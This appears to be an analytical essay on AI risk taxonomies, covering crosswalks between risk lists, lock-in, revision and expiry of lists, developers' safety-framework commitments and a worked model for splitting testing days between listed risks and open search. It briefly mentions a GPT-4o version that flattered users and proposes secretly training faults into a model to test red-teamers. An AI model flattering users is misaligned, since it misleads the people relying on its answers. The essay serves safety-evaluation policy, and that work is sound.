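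*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes two general advantages of converters. Nobody has to bear the full cost of switching, and rivals don't have to agree on a standard first. But converters often translate imperfectly. For example, many people blame most computer crashes on drivers, the software that translates between an operating system and devices such as printers.

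A converter can also keep a worse system in use. Farrell and Saloner (1992), in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces*, found that converters "can actually make matters worse". *The Economics of Networks* explains that some people buy the converter and stay with the inferior technology, even though their switching to the better one would have benefited everyone else.

Both effects can arise in the earlier example of two AI developers. The old risk list was worth 5 to each if both used it, the new list was worth 8 to each if both used it, and a developer alone on either list got 2. Suppose a crosswalk makes some results comparable across the lists, so that a developer alone on the new list gets 5.5 and one alone on the old list gets 4.5. A developer who thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will follow now expects 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 5.5 = 6.5 from moving first, up from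 4.4. Because 6.5 is more than the 5 from staying, the crosswalk gives that developer a reason to move first.

If one developer has moved, the other may have to spend 4 on new prompts to follow. Without the crosswalk, the second developer would follow, because it would get 8 − 4 = 4 by following and 2 by staying. The crosswalk raises what it gets by staying to 4.5, so the second developer stays. It gains 0.5, but the developer who moved loses 2.5.

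A crosswalk with an end date might avoid this. For example, a city council could accept translated results for two years and then require the new test. *Adoption of network technologies in the presence of converters* (Seifert and Vare, 2009) concludes that a converter may accelerate, extend or reverse lock-in, so the electricity case doesn't show that converters usually help the better system.

Farrell and Saloner also found that a company that controls one of the technologies may want to make conversion expensive. The owner of a leading risk list could make conversion harder by withholding its prompts and marking rules. MLCommons has a good reason to keep its jailbreak attacks secret, but the secrecy makes it harder for others to map them onto another list.

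### Mappings between AI risk lists

*AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) presents a free IBM tool that stores several risk lists, including those from NIST, MIT and AIR 2024, and records links between their entries. Users can add their own risks and links, so a company could add a category for sycophancy and connect it to the public lists without waiting for their owners to update them.

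IBM's entry for hallucination links to "Confabulation" in NIST's framework and "Overreliance" in a list from the security organisation OWASP. Hallucination and confabulation are two names for the same fault, but overreliance concerns how much people trust the answers. A chatbot that seldom makes things up could still have users who never check its answers. IBM accurately calls the linked entries "related risks", but a buyer in a hurry could take a good hallucination score as evidence about overreliance. Bagehorn and colleagues don't report testing how accurate the links are.

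Frameworks sometimes use the same term for different things. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) compared 13 frameworks for reducing AI risks and found that "red teaming" referred to different activities, carried out by different people. A crosswalk that matched frameworks by their terms would therefore group tests that have little in common.

Dhiman (2026) argues in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that some mappings fail because the documents regulate different things. Under the EU's AI Act, the risk tier of many systems depends on whether their intended use is on a list. NIST's framework is guidance for organisations on assessing risk in context, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI. If a lender uses AI for credit scoring, an ISO certificate shows that it has a process for managing AI, but not that the scoring system complies with the law. Dhiman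 proposes a combined taxonomy that keeps the three judgements separate, though nobody has tested it in the field.

Someone also has to write the mappings and keep them up to date. The company behind the Eticas taxonomy did part of this work by mapping the taxonomy's 10 broad risks and their subdivisions to the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, among others. But *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) notes that researchers have published many narrower taxonomies only as text in papers, so software can't readily compare them.

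A crosswalk between two risk taxonomies helps keep safety testing from narrowing by showing which risks appear in only one of them. Testers can then investigate those risks, but the crosswalk won't reveal a risk that both taxonomies omit.

Translating categories doesn't make old scores comparable with new ones, because the prompts and marking rules differ too. This contributes to lock-in, but testers could reduce the problem by keeping every prompt and answer. If the council's supplier had kept three years of answers, somebody could mark them again with sycophancy counted as a failure. The old prompts wouldn't have targeted sycophancy, so the new scores would probably be too favourable, but the council could still use them for comparison.

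### Sorting the same risks in several ways

In 2024 NIST published a draft list of 12 risks from generative AI and asked for advice on how to categorise them. Murray, Schuett and colleagues replied for the Centre for the Governance of AI, an Oxford nonprofit, in *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI* (2024). They suggested three ways to group the risks and recommended that NIST offer several, because a company that sells computing power needs a different view from one that builds chatbots. The table shows where they put four of the risks.

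| Risk in NIST's draft | When it arises | Which input it comes from | Who contributes to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data privacy | Design, training and testing | Data | Users without bad intentions |
| Confabulation | Deployment and use | Algorithm | Users without bad intentions |
| Environmental harm | Design, training and testing | Computing power | Others in the AI industry |
| Human-AI configuration, such as people trusting AI too little | Longer-term use | Algorithm | Users without bad intentions |

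A second arrangement can prompt questions that the first doesn't. The attack taxonomies have no place for sycophancy, but someone filling in the column for users without bad intentions might well think of it. In the column for longer-term use, they might think of emotional reliance.

However, sorting the 12 risks in three ways doesn't add new ones to the list. Murray and colleagues separately proposed six additions, including loss of control, and persuasion and deception. The final version that July still had 12 risk areas, according to Dhiman.

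NIST's draft also recommended red teaming to find "anomalous or unforeseen failure modes", and linked this recommendation to a risk called "Unknowns". Murray and colleagues pointed out that "Unknowns" was not one of the 12 named risks. They were right that the table was inconsistent, but the easiest correction would have been to move the recommendation under one of the named risks. Testers would then no longer have read it as an instruction to look for anything beyond that risk.

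Using several arrangements takes more work because somebody has to label every test several times. A contract will probably still specify only one arrangement. No one has tested experimentally whether testers with several arrangements find more unlisted failures than testers with one. The argument for using several is reasonable, but it rests mostly on their convenience for different readers.

### Revision, expiry and reserved space

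The EU has already added to its list of banned AI uses, which first applied in February 2025. In May 2026 negotiators agreed to ban AI-generated intimate images of people who haven't consented, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026. But the same package postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. When lawmakers reopen a law to add a risk, people can use the opportunity to delay other parts of it.

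Microsoft has promised to review its frontier safety framework every six months. Regular reviews make it less likely that a list will be neglected, but its owner still decides what to change. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind specified that monitoring after release should draw on incidents of misuse, among other evidence. Version 3.0 has no explicit link to incidents and mentions only "post-market monitoring", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

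An expiry date would put more pressure on the owner, because the list would lapse unless somebody made a case for keeping it. ISO/IEC 42001 comes close, but only its certificates expire. They typically last three years, with annual audits, and the organisation can then apply for a new one against the same 38 controls. IIHS did retire its booster-seat ratings, but in response to good results rather than a deadline.

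A taxonomy's owner could let the test grade expire for use in contracts but keep the test available for comparison with earlier years. Developers would then no longer have a commercial reason to prepare only for the old categories. If the whole list expired instead, buyers might have no test to use and nobody could continue the old series of scores.

Another method, used by engineers, is to leave room for additions in the standard itself. The makers of the Altair, a hobby computer from the mid-1970s, designed a connector that became an industry standard. As Berg describes it, the standard reserved some of the connector's pins for future functions and left others for manufacturers to use as they liked. A risk list could similarly reserve one category, with its own 1,000 prompts, for failures discovered during the year. Unlike an ordinary catch-all category, it would have a budget, and a supplier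 would have to deliver prompts for it.

Incident reports could help fill that category, as press coverage can under MLCommons' rule for new attacks. But entry conditions can keep new risks off a list. OpenAI and Meta's published conditions for tracking a risk include that it be measurable and severe. Cohere leaves out self-replication partly because research on it lacks mature methods. These are sensible ways to exclude speculation, but a newly discovered failure usually has no good measure yet. Developers could put such failures on a watch list and state what evidence would move them to the main list.

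### What developers promise about unknown risks

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve developers on whether they commit to looking for unknown risks before release. Nine scored 0% and the other three no more than 10%. Amazon and G42 suggest that red teaming might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of them describes a process for finding new risks.

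The reviewers also scored what developers promise to do after release. A score of 10% means the framework barely mentions these promises, and 50% means it covers them in fair detail but with important gaps.

| Developer | Looks for new risks after release | Has a way to act on them |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 50% | 75% |
| Cohere | 50% | 0% |
| G42 | 25% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI | 10% | 10% |
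| Amazon, NVIDIA, xAI | 10% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 0% | 10% |
| Magic, Naver | 0% | 0% |

Being good at risk management overall doesn't seem to make a company good at this. Anthropic had the highest overall score of the twelve (34%) but did badly here, while Meta, which scored 21% overall, led this table.

The scores measure documents, and a developer may do more than its documents promise. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a research paper in 2022, but the reviewers gave no credit for it because a paper doesn't show that a company still follows a practice. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, so G42's scores deserve extra caution.

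The scores were low even though the idea was already known. In an earlier version of its framework, OpenAI promised a "dedicated workstream" for adding new categories of risk and admitted that the existing ones were almost certainly incomplete. The later version that SaferAI reviewed had no such commitment. OpenAI narrowed its published plan without any outside standard forcing it to.

Software could replace some of the human work in open search with computing time. A language model can write thousands of test questions, as in the work by Perez and colleagues, but a person or another model still has to recognise that a strange answer is a problem. An automated judge with a list of violations would have the same difficulty as AILuminate's annotators.

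### Dividing 100 days between the list and everything else

How much time a team should spend on open search depends on how much it thinks the list leaves out. Suppose a team has 100 days to test a chatbot. The chatbot has 100 failures of listed kinds, and each day spent on the list finds 5% of those that remain. Finding one is worth 1 point. There may also be severe failures of unlisted kinds, worth 50 points each. A day of open search has only a 1% chance of finding any particular one, because nobody knows what to look for. (All these figures are invented.)

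If the team expects *U* severe unlisted failures and spends *y* days on open search, the points it can expect are:

100 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ʸ) + 50 × *U* × (1 − 0.99ʸ)

The table shows the number of days that maximizes this total. An expected number of 0.1 means a one in ten chance of one severe unlisted failure.

| Severe unlisted failures expected | Best number of days on open search | Listed failures found | Chance of finding a given severe failure |
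|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 99% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 34 | 97% | 29% |
| 1 | 46 | 94% | 37% |
| 2 | 57 | 89% | 44% |

Open search is worth so many days in this example because a team finds very few additional failures in its last days on the list. A team that moves 34 days from the list to open search misses fewer than three more of the 100 listed failures. The right number of days also depends on how bad the unlisted failures are. If each were worth 5 points instead of 50, a team that expected one of them should spend only 8 days on open search.

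Most of these searches would find nothing. A team that thinks there is a 50% chance of one severe failure, and spends 34 days looking for it, will find nothing about 86% of the time. It should then lower its estimate only to about 42%, since it could easily have missed the failure. If it faces the same choice the next year, with a new set of listed failures, the best number of days falls from 34 to 31, whereas a manager who divided the budget according to last year's findings would give the search no days.

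A developer could roughly estimate *U* by having two teams search separately. Suppose each team finds 10 unlisted failures, and five of these are the same. Each team has found half of what the other found, which suggests that each has found about half of all unlisted failures. The total would then be about 20, of which the two teams together have found 15. The estimate will be too low if both teams search in the same way, so it would be better to choose teams with different training, such as security engineers and nurses.

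### Comparing, auditing and enforcing open search

Regulators and buyers have good reasons to prefer a fixed test. If one developer finds six new failures through open search and another finds none, the second developer's model may be safer, or its testers may be less skilled or less willing to look. A developer could also meet a requirement for open search by having a few junior staff spend an afternoon on it.

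An auditor can at least check what went into the search for new risks. In its criteria, SaferAI asks developers to state how much time, money and access the searchers get, what expertise they have, and why this is enough, and to give the same information about a separate search by outsiders. This information is easy to verify, but it doesn't show that anyone searched well. Anthropic's outside reviews, for example, cover only "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

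Planted faults could measure searchers' skill as well as show whether lists narrow their attention. If a team finds six of ten faults that somebody has secretly trained into a version of the model, its failure to find anything new in the real version is fairly reassuring, but the same failure would mean very little from a team that found only one. The developer would have to pay for the extra training, and the planted faults would have to be unlike the entries on the list.

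Testers can search for failures first and compare models afterward. Once they discover a failure, they can write a fixed test for it and run it on every model, as OpenAI did for its own models after releasing a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. Open search then adds new entries to the common list, and buyers don't have to compare the searches. This is the most convincing reply to the objection, although it works across the industry only if the company that finds a failure tells its competitors.

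Enforcement is harder. The EU's duty to look for other risks doesn't set a minimum amount of searching. A California law, SB-53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A promise of 30 days of open search by named outsiders would be much easier to enforce than NVIDIA's statement that it may test for emerging risks. But developers write their own frameworks, so the threat of a fine gives them a reason to choose the vaguer wording. A regulator could remove that incentive by setting the minimum number of days.
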